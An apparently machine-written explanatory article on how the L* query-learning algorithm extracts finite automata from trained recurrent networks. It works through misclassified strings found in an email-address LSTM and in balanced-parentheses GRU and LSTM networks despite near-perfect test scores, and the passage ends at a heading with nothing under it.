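# Errors That Query Learning Finds in Recurrent Networks with Perfect Test Scores

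## How L* questions a trained network

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it computes a new state vector, a list of real numbers, from the previous state vector and that symbol. If a classifier is added that maps the final state vector to "accept" or "reject", the network can label every string over the alphabet. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, call this combination an *RNN-acceptor*. They trained GRUs and LSTMs, two RNN designs in which learned gates control how much of the old state vector carries over at each step.

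In formal language theory, a *language* is a set of strings, and the *target language* is the set that the trainers want the network to accept. Researchers in this area favour small artificial targets, such as all binary strings that never contain 000, because a person can work out the correct label of any string from the definition. A network can label every string in its training and test sets correctly and still accept a different language, because those sets contain only finitely many of the infinitely many possible strings.

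When errors are rare, drawing more random strings is a slow way to find the ones that such a network gets wrong. Weiss and colleagues used an algorithm called L* to get a small finite machine that behaves like the network, and L* often turned up misclassified strings in the process.

The finite machine is a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA). It has finitely many states, including one initial state and some accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends. The languages that DFAs can recognise are called *regular* languages. For example, the language 1* contains the empty string and every string made only of 1s. A DFA for it needs two states. It starts in an accepting state and moves at the first 0 to a rejecting state, where it stays. An RNN-acceptor is also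 a state machine, but its states are vectors of real numbers, and it may have infinitely many.

### The algorithm

Dana Angluin published L* in 1987. It learns an unknown regular language by sending two kinds of query to a *teacher*, which can be anything able to answer them. In a *membership query*, L* submits a string and the teacher answers "accept" or "reject". In an *equivalence query*, L* submits a DFA, its current *hypothesis*, and the teacher either answers "equivalent" or returns a *counterexample*, a string that the hypothesis and the teacher label differently.

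Weiss and colleagues used the trained network as the teacher in L*. Its answers may be wrong, since the network is being tested for errors. L* reconstructs whatever language the network accepts, including its mistakes.

L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and the cell for prefix *u* and suffix *v* holds the network's label for the joined string *uv*. If two prefixes have identical rows, then no continuation tried so far separates them, and L* treats them as the same state. At the start the only prefix and the only suffix are the empty string, written ε. The table also carries a row for every prefix extended by one symbol, since these rows determine the transitions. The loop then goes like this:

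1. Close the table. If an extended prefix has a row that matches none of the listed prefixes, it stands for a new state. L* adds it to the list and fills in the missing cells with membership queries.
2. Make the table consistent. If two prefixes have the same row, but the same next symbol leads them to different rows, they were different states after all. L* adds a suffix that exposes the difference.
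3. Build a hypothesis with one state for each distinct row, and submit it as an equivalence query.
4. On "equivalent", stop. On a counterexample, add that string and all its prefixes to the list and return to step 1.

This version of L* comes from *Learning Automata* (2024), a one-page write-up adapted from Angluin's paper. The 2018 supplement by Weiss and colleagues gives a variant that handles a counterexample by adding one suffix as a new column.

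If all the answers L* receives fit a single regular language, it ends after polynomially many steps with the unique smallest DFA for that language, according to *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). Running a trained network on a string answers a membership query definitively, but equivalence queries are harder to answer. The network's language may also not be regular, since some RNN architectures can count without a fixed limit. In that case, no DFA is correct and the loop has no natural stopping point.

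### Three labels for each string

Every string has three labels, one each from the target, the network and the hypothesis. A string is a *counterexample* if the hypothesis and the network label it differently, and a *network error* if the target and the network label it differently. L* does not use the target's labels, so it cannot determine whether a counterexample is also a network error.

A person with the target's definition can tell, and the rule is short. Take any counterexample. If the hypothesis agreed with the target on that string, then the network, which differs from the hypothesis, differs from the target as well, and the string is a network error. If the hypothesis disagreed with the target, the network must have the only other label there is, which is the target's. The network was right and the hypothesis was wrong. So a counterexample is a network error exactly when the hypothesis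 agreed with the target on that string. (This depends on there being two labels. With three, all the parties could differ from one another.)

An equivalence query cannot return a string that the hypothesis and the network both misclassify, because it returns only strings on which the two disagree.

### A network with one wrong string

A small example that can be worked by hand shows all of this. Suppose the alphabet is {0, 1}, the target language is 1*, and the network accepts every string in 1* but also mistakenly accepts 00.

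L* first queries ε, which the network accepts, and then its two extensions, 0 and 1. The network rejects 0 and accepts 1. The row for 0 differs from the row for ε, the only prefix listed so far, so 0 becomes a new state and L* queries 00 and 01. The network accepts 00 and rejects 01. After these five membership queries, the table is closed and the hypothesis is a DFA with two states. Reading a 1 leaves the state unchanged and reading a 0 switches it, so the DFA accepts every string with an even number of 0s.

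The network's only error is accepting 00. L* queried the network on that string, recorded "accept" in its table and built a hypothesis that also accepts it, so the error will not appear as a counterexample. Comparing the network's answers with the target would have caught it at the fourth or fifth query.

The string 100 is a counterexample: the hypothesis accepts it because it has two 0s, but the network rejects it. The strings 001 and 010 are also counterexamples. Here are the labels at this point.

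| String | Target | Network | Hypothesis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | accept | accept | accept | all agree |
| 00 | reject | accept | accept | network error, no counterexample |
| 100 | reject | reject | accept | counterexample, no network error |

L* adds 1, 10 and 100 as prefixes. The prefixes 0 and 10 had looked alike, but the network accepts 00 and rejects 100, so L* adds the suffix 0 to distinguish them. This suffix also leads L* to distinguish ε from 1, so it adds the suffix 00. The second hypothesis has four states and accepts 1* together with 00 followed by any number of 1s. The string 001 is a counterexample, which the network again correctly rejects. The third hypothesis has five states and accepts exactly the strings the network accepts.

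So the extraction succeeds completely, with two counterexamples along the way, and neither of them is the error.

If the network's only error is instead on 000, one symbol longer, the same five opening queries all get answers that match the target, and L*'s first hypothesis is 1* itself. The hypothesis and the network differ only on 000, and since the hypothesis agrees with the target there, that counterexample is a network error. Whether an error appears as a counterexample or only in the answer to a membership query thus depends on which strings L* has asked about before it forms a hypothesis. The tables that Weiss and colleagues published for their faulty networks list only counterexamples, so they omit any error that came up solely in a membership query.

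The stray string also has a price in states. Two strings can share a state of a DFA only if every continuation gets the same label after both of them. For 1* this gives the two states described above. Now add the single string made of *k* zeros, and count:

- The empty string needs a state of its own, since either a run of 1s or the *k* zeros may follow.
- All non-empty strings of 1s share one state.
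- The strings of one zero, two zeros and so on up to *k* − 1 zeros need a state each, because each of them is a different number of zeros short of the exception. That makes *k* − 1 states.
- The string of *k* zeros needs one, which accepts but allows nothing acceptable afterwards.
- Everything else shares one dead state.

The sum is *k* + 3. That gives the five states found above for 00, and 23 states instead of 2 for a stray string of twenty zeros. A DFA can represent an exception only with a chain of states leading to it. A network with many scattered errors can therefore have a very large minimal DFA even though its target has a small one, and L* slows down badly as its table grows. In the 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues report that with networks that had not learned the target, a run usually produced several misclassified strings early on, then a large DFA, then a timeout.

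The size of a hypothesis can prove that the network makes errors. Each distinct row in the table rests on labels that the network gave, so the hypothesis can never have more states than the smallest DFA for the network's language. If it has more states than the smallest DFA for the *target*, the two languages must differ, and the network makes at least one error. In the example, the second hypothesis has four states and the target needs only two, which is enough to prove that the network makes an error. But a hypothesis with the right number of states does not prove that the network is free of errors. "An even number of 0s" had exactly the right number of states and was wrong about both the target and the network.

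### Equivalence queries on a network

In the hand-worked case, it was easy to see that 100 refutes the first hypothesis. With a real network, someone has to search for a counterexample. If the teacher were itself a DFA, a complete procedure could compare the two machines, but *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) notes that the check is no longer routine when the teacher is a more expressive model. A program cannot work through all of a network's state vectors, because they do not form a finite list. One substitute is a *random sampler*, which draws strings uniformly, runs both the network and the hypothesis on each, and returns the first string on which they differ. Weiss and colleagues use it as their comparison method. A random sampler can easily miss a rare counterexample. In the example with *k* zeros, when *k* = 20, the only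 string that can refute the hypothesis 1* is one of about a million binary strings of its length.

Their own method uses an *abstraction*, a division of the space of state vectors into finitely many regions. Treating each region as one state, with its label and transitions set by the first state vector found in it, gives a DFA that roughly imitates the network. The program explores this DFA and the hypothesis in parallel, shortest strings first, and records which hypothesis state goes with which region. If the network's label for the string just reached differs from the hypothesis's, that string is a counterexample. If two strings *u* and *v* reach the same region but different hypothesis states, there is some continuation *s* for which the hypothesis labels *us* and *vs* differently, because L*'s hypotheses are minimal. The abstraction must label them alike, so at least one of the two machines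 is wrong about the network, and the program runs the network on *us* and *vs* to find out which. If the network's label for either string differs from the hypothesis's, that string goes back to L* as a counterexample. Otherwise, the region contains state vectors that the network treats differently, so the program splits it and resumes the comparison. In the example above, if the network's state vectors after 10 and after 100 fell in the same region, the program would run this check, because the hypothesis puts the two strings in different states, and would find 100 as the counterexample.

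Every counterexample from this procedure is a real disagreement, since the network itself has labelled the string. The answer "equivalent" means only that the exploration ended without a conflict, so the hypothesis matches the current abstraction, and they may both be wrong about the network in the same way. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, in the later journal article *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples (Extended Version)*, repeat the 2018 paper's statement that agreement between the two guarantees nothing about the network. The risk of a false pass is greatest at the start, when the abstraction is a single region and a very small DFA can pass. To reduce this risk, the program tries a known accepted string and a known rejected string at every equivalence query or, for some networks in the extended version, a batch of random strings before it lets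 a hypothesis pass. It also makes the first split along the ten dimensions in which the conflicting state vectors differ most, which allows up to 1,024 regions, while each later split adds just one. Some false passes still occurred on networks trained on small random automata.

The program returns the shortest counterexample it has available, because long ones tended to make the hypothesis far larger without improving it much. The misclassified strings in the published tables are therefore short enough for a person to check against the target by eye.

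*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) goes beyond RNNs and applies query learning to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

### Which networks entered the 2018 experiments

Errors in a badly trained network would be unsurprising, so it matters how the networks were selected. In the 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues trained every network to 100% accuracy on its training set and kept only those that also scored at least 99.9% on a separate development set. That set held up to 1,000 uniformly drawn words of each of the lengths 1, 4, 7, ..., 28. (The supplement starts the list at 4.) The set therefore had at most 10,000 words, and a network could get up to ten wrong and still qualify. Some networks exceeded this requirement and also had a perfect score on a test set of their own, half valid strings and half invalid.

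Weiss and colleagues drew the development set's words uniformly at random and did not control the proportion of valid to invalid ones. For a target whose valid strings are rare among random ones, such as email addresses, almost every word in the set is invalid, so a network that rejected everything would score close to 100%. The training set rules out such a network. For those languages, Weiss and colleagues' 2018 paper describes building valid strings with purpose-made generators and making invalid ones by altering valid strings in up to nine places, so a network had to classify both kinds correctly to reach 100% on the training set.

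In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues state the 99.9% condition only for the networks trained on balanced parentheses and on email addresses. They retrained the networks for the smaller regular languages differently, using 5,000 training strings of lengths 1 to 100 with a label for every prefix of every string. They stopped training a network once it scored perfectly on a validation set of 1,000 strings for three epochs in a row, or after 100 epochs if it never did. Some of those networks ended well short of a perfect score, but Weiss and colleagues still report extractions from them.

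## A network for email addresses that accepts 25.net

Networks with perfect scores that still got simple strings wrong were "annoyingly frequent", Weiss and colleagues write in the 2018 paper, and the case they pick to show it is an LSTM for email addresses. Its target language is a deliberately simplified form of address. Weiss and colleagues define it with a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in strings, which is the same in both versions of the paper. With L for any lower-case letter and D for any digit, it amounts to this:

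`L(L|D)*@(L|D)+.(com|net|co.LL)`

This pattern matches a lower-case letter, any number of further letters or digits, an @ sign, at least one letter or digit, and then one of the endings .com, .net or .co.XY, where X and Y are any two letters (as in .co.uk). In most programming languages an unescaped dot matches any character, but the program that made the valid strings used literal dots, so it makes sense to read them that way here. The alphabet has 38 symbols: 26 letters, ten digits, the @ sign and the dot.

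A DFA for this language is small. It needs one state for each stage an address can have reached:

- nothing read yet, inside the first name, just after the @, inside the second name, and just after the dot that follows it (5 states)
- partway through an ending, after c, co, n, ne, co. or co.X (6 states)
- a complete address (1 state)
- a dead state for strings that can no longer become valid (1 state)

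That makes 13.

### The training data

According to the 2018 supplement by Weiss and colleagues, the LSTM had a hidden size of 100 and was trained on 40,000 strings of lengths 0 to 34, exactly half of them valid. It correctly classified every training string and all 2,000 strings in a test set that was drawn from the same source and was also half valid.

Weiss and colleagues generated valid addresses by drawing two random sequences of 2 to 8 characters, putting an @ between them and adding one of the permitted endings. They made invalid strings by adding, removing, changing or moving up to nine characters in valid ones. In the extended version of their paper, they say that the invalid strings were a mixture of these mutated strings and random ones. Its table of counterexamples matches the 2018 table to the hundredth of a second, so both versions describe the same network, and the 2018 account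 of the training data is probably less complete.

### The eight counterexamples

L*'s first hypothesis here is a DFA with a single state that rejects everything. To stop this hypothesis from passing, Weiss and colleagues supplied an accepted string, `0@m.com`, the shortest valid string in the training set. The search then found seven more counterexamples by itself.

The published table gives the labels of the network and the target. The hypothesis's label is always the opposite of the network's.

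| String | Search time (s) | Hypothesis | Network | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `0@m.com` | supplied | reject | accept | accept |
| `@@y.net` | 2.93 | accept | reject | reject |
| `25.net` | 1.60 | reject | accept | reject |
| `5x.nem` | 2.34 | reject | accept | reject |
| `0ch.nom` | 8.01 | accept | reject | reject |
| `9s.not` | 3.29 | accept | reject | reject |
| `2hs.net` | 3.56 | reject | accept | reject |
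| `@cp.net` | 4.43 | accept | reject | reject |

Three of the eight are network errors: `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`. All three are *false acceptances*, strings that the network accepts but that are outside the target language. None of them contains an @ sign, which every address must have. `5x.nem` also has an ending that is not on the list. `25.net` and `5x.nem` are too short as well, since the shortest valid address has seven characters: one on each side of the @, the @ itself and a four-character ending.

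The first of these errors took little searching. Finding `@@y.net` and `25.net` took about four and a half seconds in total, not counting the time L* spent building hypotheses in between.

The network correctly rejected the other four strings that the search found. `@@y.net` and `@cp.net` have nothing in front of the @, and `@@y.net` also has an extra @. `0ch.nom` and `9s.not` have no @ and a wrong ending. The hypothesis had accepted all four strings, so L* had to revise it each time.

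The rows seem to be in chronological order, since the last search time, 4.43 seconds, is the one that Weiss and colleagues give for the final counterexample. If so, the network had already accepted `25.net` and `5x.nem` when L* produced the hypothesis that accepted `0ch.nom`. L* had probably generalised from those two answers to a wider family of strings without an @, but the network did not accept all of them.

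The three false acceptances and four correct rejections fit too many rules to show which one the network follows instead. The network rejects `9s.not`, so a missing @ is not enough to make it accept a string, and it accepts `5x.nem`, so it does not require a correct ending.

### The zero in 0@m.com

The supplied string, `0@m.com`, starts with a digit, but the printed pattern requires a letter at the start. The table nevertheless lists the string as valid. The same conflict appears in the 2018 paper and the extended version, so Weiss and colleagues did not introduce it when they prepared the journal article.

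The printed pattern is more likely to be wrong than the table. Weiss and colleagues took `0@m.com` from the valid half of the training set, so the program that labelled the training data allowed a digit as the first character. They also don't mention a special rule for the first character when they describe the generator. If the generator drew both names from letters and digits alike, about 28% of its addresses (10 in 36) would start with a digit and break the printed pattern.

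The string `0@m.com` is also oddly short. A generator that makes names of at least two characters cannot produce an address shorter than nine characters, and this one has seven. Perhaps the generator also made one-character names, or perhaps a mutation shortened a longer address and the labelling program found that the result was still valid. The maximum length doesn't fit well either. The longest address the generator can make has 23 characters, and nine added characters bring it to 32, but the training set goes up to 34. Random strings among the invalid ones would explain that, but the published description of the data is in any case only approximate.

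The three strings that the network wrongly accepted are invalid on both readings of the pattern, because they lack an @ and both readings require one. The four strings that it correctly rejected are also invalid on both readings. Only the status of `0@m.com` depends on the reading. If the printed pattern were the true target, accepting `0@m.com` would be a fourth false acceptance, but the network would have learned it from a wrong label in its training data.

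### Why a useless DFA still yields real errors

The extraction failed to produce a readable model of the network. After 178 seconds, L* produced a DFA with 134 states. The search refuted it 4.43 seconds later with `@cp.net`, and L* was still working on the next hypothesis when the 400-second limit ran out. Weiss and colleagues report that the 134-state DFA's accuracy on the training set was nearly random. Half of that set is valid, so a DFA that rejected everything would have scored 50%.

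The seven searches for counterexamples took only about 26 seconds in total. Nearly all the rest of the time went into L*'s table, which is slow to fill with an alphabet this large. A table for 134 states needs a row for each of at least 134 × 38 = 5,092 extended prefixes, and every new suffix requires one more membership query per row.

The three errors don't depend on any of this. One can confirm that `25.net` is an error by running the network, which accepts it, and checking the pattern, which requires an @. Neither step uses the DFA. The DFA only supplied a prediction that the network contradicted, and even a poor hypothesis can do that if it is right about the string. Each of the three hypotheses that exposed a network error correctly rejected the string that the network accepted.

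The failed DFA has 134 states, while the target needs only 13. The extra states are enough to prove that the network has not learned the target, even without an example of a misclassified string. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour is too complicated for any small DFA to represent.

These three errors are also only the ones that came up as counterexamples. L* had the network label at least 5,092 different strings to fill its table. A few lines of code could have checked each label against the pattern, but the papers do not report such a check. The table very likely contained other errors, given how readily the network accepted strings without an @.

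### Random sampling and clustering on the same network

Weiss and colleagues gave the random sampler the same 400 seconds and the same supplied string. It found no other counterexample.

That is about what one should expect, because a uniformly drawn string of six characters ends in .net only once in 38⁴ = 2,085,136 draws on average. The sampler would need about 1.4 million draws for an even chance of seeing one such string, and it takes at most 1,000 at each length. Even then, the network might well reject the string. The sampler could also have succeeded by finding a string that the hypothesis wrongly accepted, as the other search did with `@@y.net`. But the hypothesis and the network both reject almost every uniform string, so random draws are unlikely to find one on which they disagree.

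They also tried *k*-means clustering, an older extraction method. It groups the state vectors that the network passes through on its training strings into *k* clusters of nearby vectors and treats each cluster as one state of a DFA. With values of *k* up to 100, it returned an automaton that rejects every string. Weiss and colleagues used equal numbers of valid and invalid training strings for this, so a lack of valid examples was not the reason. They don't explain the result, but the clusters may have been too coarse. An automaton has to get at least seven transitions in a row right to accept even the shortest address, and a single bad cluster along the way can send every address to a rejecting state.

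An automaton that rejects everything disagrees with the network on every string the network accepts, valid or not, so the disagreements don't show which strings are errors. The clustering method also has no step that tests its automaton against the network and revises it, so this automaton is its final result.

### What the uniform check could have caught

For email addresses, the 2018 requirement of 99.9% accuracy on uniformly drawn strings of lengths 1, 4, 7, ..., 28 places almost no constraint on the network.

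Take strings of length *n*, and allow a digit in first place, which gives the larger count. An address ending in .com or .net has *n* − 5 characters in its two names, and the @ can stand in *n* − 6 places. An address ending in .co.XY has two characters fewer for its names, but 26² = 676 possible endings. The number of valid addresses is therefore

2(*n* − 6) · 36^(*n*−5) + 676(*n* − 8) · 36^(*n*−7),

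where the second term counts only from *n* = 9 onwards. Dividing by 38^*n*, the number of all strings of that length, gives the share of valid ones:

| Length | Valid addresses among uniform strings |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | none |
| 7 | 1 in 44 million |
| 16 | 1 in 5.9 million |
| 25 | 1 in 5.0 million |
| 28 | 1 in 5.0 million |

The share is highest at length 25, so it stays well below one in a million at every length in the check. The expected number of valid addresses across all 10,000 strings is about 0.0012, so only about one such set in 800 would contain any. A classifier that rejected every string would score 100% on the sets with no valid address. On a set with one valid address, it would score 99.99% and still qualify.

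The check is just as weak against false acceptances of the kind that L* found. It includes no six-character strings, so it cannot contain `25.net` or `5x.nem`. `2hs.net` has seven characters, but the chance of drawing it is one in 114 billion each time. A network with a much worse fault, one that accepted *every* string ending in .net, would almost certainly have qualified with a perfect score too, because the chance that the set contains any such string is about 0.4%.

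### How often the training data lacked an @

That leaves the training and test sets, where mutation should have produced many invalid strings without an @. The repository that accompanies the ICML paper, tech-srl's *Lstar Extraction* (2018), might have shown exactly how many. But its README lists only the Tomita grammars, a set of small binary languages, as ready-made targets and does not describe the email data, so the number has to be estimated.

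A typical address has about 17 characters. If each edit is equally likely to add, remove, change or move a character at a random position, about one edit in 34 will remove or change the @. Roughly 3% of the mutated strings would then lack an @ after one edit each, and about 24% after nine. If all 20,000 invalid training strings came from mutation, between about 600 and 4,700 of them had no @, and the test set had between 30 and 240 more, all of which the network rejected.

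The network therefore cannot be ignoring the @ altogether. It more likely fails on short strings. Removing the @ from a generated address leaves at least eight characters, with both names run together. Mutation can produce a string like `25.net` from the generator's shortest addresses only by deleting the @ and two characters from the names while leaving the ending intact. On the assumptions above, the expected number of strings in the whole training set with two letters or digits followed by `.net` is below one. One-character names, which may have occurred judging by `0@m.com`, would make such strings easier to produce, because `2@5.net` without its @ is already `25.net`, but even then there would have been only a handful.

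The choice of endings in the training data may also have contributed to the error. According to Weiss and colleagues, the generator chose uniformly from .com, .net and all the .co.XY endings. If all 678 endings were equally likely, only about 30 of 20,000 valid training strings ended in .net, and mutation would have turned very few of those into strings without an @. If the three types of ending were equally likely, thousands would have ended in .net. All seven counterexamples that the search found end in .net or something close to it, which would fit the first reading. But the search returns the first disagreement it reaches, so this is weak evidence about where the network's errors are concentrated.

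## Networks for balanced parentheses

Unlike the email language, which has a DFA with 13 states, the language of balanced parentheses has no DFA, so every hypothesis that L* proposes must misclassify some string. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on this language, mainly to compare their search for counterexamples with random sampling, and found that one of the networks accepts an unbalanced string.

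The alphabet has 28 symbols: the letters a to z and the two brackets. A string is valid if every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later in the string and no closing bracket is left over. Letters can appear anywhere. For example, `a(a)ba` and `()(())` are valid, but `)(` is not. The *nesting depth* of a string is the largest number of brackets open at the same time, which is 1 in `a(a)ba` and 2 in `()(())`.

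A DFA cannot recognise this language because it would have to count without limit. After three opening brackets, `)))` completes a valid string, but after four it doesn't, so the DFA needs different states for three and four. The same holds for any two numbers, so it would need infinitely many states. If the depth is limited to *n*, *n* + 2 states are enough, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to *n* and a dead state.

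This rules out the argument used against the email network, where a hypothesis with more states than the target's DFA proved an error. Here even a huge hypothesis would be compatible with a perfect network. But a network that stores its state in numbers of fixed precision has only finitely many possible state vectors, so its language is regular and it must get some string wrong. An error that appears only in strings with billions of brackets matters little, so the important measure is how deep the nesting has to be before errors begin.

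### The two networks and their data

One network is a GRU and the other an LSTM, both with two layers and a hidden size of 50. The 2018 supplement by Weiss and colleagues gives the sizes of the training sets:

| | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Training strings | 44,697 | 44,816 |
| Of which valid | 25,243 | 28,781 |
| Lengths | 0–73 | 0–81 |

The valid strings reach depth 11. Weiss and colleagues made the invalid strings the same way as for the email addresses. They don't explain why more than half of each set is valid, but a likely reason is that many mutations, such as those that only change a letter, leave a string balanced. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* notes the same effect in its own method of generating strings for a similar language.

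Both networks classified their whole training set correctly. Unlike the email network, they have no reported score on a separate test set with many valid strings. The only held-out check used uniformly drawn strings and had a threshold of 99.9%.

### One level at a time

L*'s first hypothesis can be worked out by hand, assuming the network labels very short strings correctly. It accepts the empty string and single letters and rejects `(` and `)`. L* has no other evidence to separate the two brackets yet, so it treats them as leading to the same state. A closing bracket after `(` leads back to the accepting state, so the hypothesis also accepts `))`. That string was the first counterexample for both networks.

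The second hypothesis is correct for nesting up to depth 1. The search refuted it with the counterexample `(())`, and L* moved on to depth 2. Each later counterexample added one more level. The times below are the same in the 2018 paper and the extended version, so both describe the same two networks. "*n* levels" means *n* opening brackets followed by *n* closing brackets.

| Counterexample | GRU (s) | LSTM (s) |
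|---|---|---|
| `))` | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 levels | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 levels | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 4 levels | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 levels | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 levels | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 7 levels | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 8 levels | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 9 levels | – | 14.0 |
| unbalanced string with `v` | 10.7 | – |
| string with `a` and `z` | 8.3 | – |

The network classified every string down to "9 levels" correctly, and the hypothesis misclassified all of them.

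The regular progression fits the way the abstraction works. Suppose the hypothesis handles nesting to depth *n*. There are *n* brackets open after *n* opening brackets, and also after *n* + 1 opening brackets and one closing bracket, but the second string has sent the hypothesis to its dead state. If the network's state vectors for the two strings fall in the same region, the program runs its usual check by appending *n* closing brackets to each, and the second completed string is the next counterexample in the table.

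### The string that the GRU wrongly accepts

After eight levels the GRU's progression breaks off. A single bracket decides whether the next two strings are valid, and text copies made from the PDFs by software disagree about the number of brackets in some rows. Counted from the table in the extended version, the strings are:

| Counterexample | Opening | Closing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 opening, `v`, 1 opening, 8 closing | 9 | 8 | one bracket never closed |
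| 8 opening, `a`, `()`, `z`, 9 closing | 9 | 10 | one closing bracket too many |

The string with `v` is a false acceptance. Weiss and colleagues state that the network accepts it and the hypothesis rejected it. The hypothesis was right by coincidence, since it rejected every string with more than eight open brackets and this one is invalid.

The program may have found this string through the same kind of check as before. After eight opening brackets, `v` and a ninth opening bracket, nine brackets are open. If the GRU's state vector at that point lay in the region for eight open brackets, the program would have tried eight closing brackets as the continuation. The GRU accepted the resulting string even though one bracket was never closed. The papers don't report whether it also accepts the string without the `v`, so it is unclear whether that letter, which should make no difference, contributes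 to the error.

The string with `a` and `z` is also invalid by this count, but the table gives no labels for it, so either the GRU or the hypothesis could have wrongly accepted it. If the GRU did, the string is a second network error. The hypothesis seems more likely, since Weiss and colleagues describe only the penultimate counterexample as an input that the network misclassifies.

L* had to fit the wrong acceptance into its next hypothesis, which produced a malformed automaton. Both versions print it as a diagram, and it only vaguely resembles the earlier ones. It no longer describes balanced parentheses to any depth, so Weiss and colleagues report a depth of 8 for the GRU's extraction, based on the last regular hypothesis. The automaton they finally extracted still agreed with the GRU on 99.98% of the training strings.

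### Why the LSTM is not in the clear

The LSTM's table of counterexamples contains no network error. The equivalence query on the depth-8 hypothesis returned a string with nine levels of nesting, which the network had correctly accepted. L* was still building its next hypothesis when the 400 seconds ran out. The program therefore never ran an equivalence query on a depth-9 hypothesis, so it could not find errors that only such a query would reveal.

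The timeout suggests that the LSTM mislabelled some strings. If it had labelled every string correctly, L* would have needed only 11 states for depth 9, which means 11 × 28 = 308 extended prefixes and about ten suffixes, or a table of some 3,000 cells. For the email network, L* filled a table with at least 5,092 rows in 178 seconds. It needed at least eight columns to tell 134 states apart, so that table had over 40,000 cells. All the searches on the LSTM together took less than 47 seconds, so L* had plenty of time for a small table. The table probably kept growing because the network's answers did not fit a depth-9 automaton. In that case the errors were in the answers to membership queries, which the published tables leave out.

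Weiss and colleagues seem to have thought so too. They remark in the 2018 paper that runs on networks that have not learned the target end in a timeout, and they add in a footnote that this also happened with the parentheses LSTM. But they give no string that the LSTM misclassified, so the evidence against it remains circumstantial.

### The random sampler

For comparison, Weiss and colleagues ran L* on the same two networks with a random sampler answering the equivalence queries. For each query, it drew up to 1,000 uniform strings of length 1, then up to 1,000 of length 2, and so on until it found a counterexample. It had the same 400 seconds and the same two starting strings as the abstraction method. (These were the empty string and `)`, which L* asks about at the start anyway.)

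| Network | Method | Depth reached | Agreement with network on training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | abstraction | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | random sampler | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | abstraction | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | random sampler | 3 | 94.19% |

On the GRU, the sampler found `))` and then, after 32.6 seconds, `(()i)ma`. On the LSTM, it found `))`, `tg(gu()uh)` and, after 231.5 seconds, `((wviw(iac)r)mrsnqqb)iew`. The networks classified all of these strings correctly, so the sampler found no network errors.

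The agreement figures make the shallow automata look better than they are. An automaton that is correct to depth 2 agrees with the GRU on every invalid training string and on every valid one with at most two levels of nesting. The 12.88% of strings on which they disagree must therefore be the roughly 5,800 valid strings with deeper nesting. The other 77% of the valid strings have at most two levels.

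Uniform strings are often balanced, but hardly ever in a useful way. Only one symbol in 14 is a bracket on average, so about 60% of strings of length 7 consist of letters alone. They are valid, and the network and the hypothesis both accept them. To refute a hypothesis that is correct to depth 1, the sampler needs a valid string with at least two levels, which takes four brackets in the right order. In general, the share of strings of length *n* that are valid and reach depth *d* is

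(13/14)^*n* · Σ_k C(*n*, 2*k*) · D_k / 26^(2*k*),

where C(*n*, 2*k*) counts the ways to place *k* pairs of brackets in the string and D_k counts the valid orders of those brackets that reach depth *d*. The lengths in this table are those of the three nested strings that the sampler found:

| Length | At least 2 levels | At least 3 levels | At least 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 74 million | none |
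| 10 | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 3.1 million | 1 in 9.7 billion |
| 24 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |

The sampler was lucky to find `(()i)ma` so early, since only about one in 22 batches of 1,000 strings of that length contains a nested valid string. Longer strings would have given better odds, but the sampler works upwards from length 1 at every query, and each further level takes far more draws than the last. The abstraction method doesn't depend on luck in this way because it gets the closing brackets from the hypothesis.

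By the same formula, the 10,000 strings in the held-out check should include about 19 valid strings with any nesting, and about 0.3 with three or more levels. A network could have failed on every nested string and still scored about 99.8%. The training set rules out such failures for shallow nesting, but not for nesting nine levels deep.

Weiss and colleagues also tried *k*-means clustering on both networks, with up to 100 clusters. The best automata it produced roughly resembled one for nesting to depth 3, but they also accepted some unbalanced strings. These errors are not evidence against the networks, because the method does not check whether the networks accept the same strings.

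### Did the GRU overfit?

In the 2018 paper, Weiss and colleagues write that the GRU overfitted to random peculiarities of its training data. The extended version attributes the overfitting to the particularly deeply nested examples.

Their own figures give this some support. The last LSTM hypothesis accepts exactly the balanced strings up to depth 8. The LSTM labelled all its training strings correctly, so the two can disagree there only on valid strings deeper than 8. They disagree on 0.02% of the training set, which is 7 to 11 strings after allowing for rounding, so at most 11 of the 28,781 valid strings had nine or more levels. The GRU's training set was probably similar, since it reached the same depth and presumably came from the same generator. Mutating so few deep strings would have produced few deep invalid ones. The GRU's known error has nine open brackets, the depth at which training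 examples become scarce.

But that only shows that the training data had few deep examples. A network might memorise so few strings, which would be overfitting in the usual sense. Or it might never learn to tell eight open brackets from nine, but still classify those strings correctly by some rough rule. Neither version of the paper compares the misclassified string with the deep training strings, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

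The architecture may also have contributed to the errors. Every number in a GRU's state vector stays between −1 and 1, so the network has to represent every nesting depth within a fixed range. An LSTM's memory is unbounded, so it can keep adding to a count. If the GRU could not keep the depths distinct within that range, more training data might not have helped much.

The obvious test would be to retrain the network with several thousand more strings, valid and invalid, nested 9 to 11 levels deep, and see whether the first error moves to a greater depth. Another would be to cut the training data off at depth 6 and see whether errors start at 7. Weiss and colleagues report neither experiment, and they trained only one GRU on this language, so a different random initialisation alone might have given another result. The public code from tech-srl lets users define a language, train a network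 on it and run the extraction, so these tests would not be difficult to set up.

### Logical queries on another parentheses network

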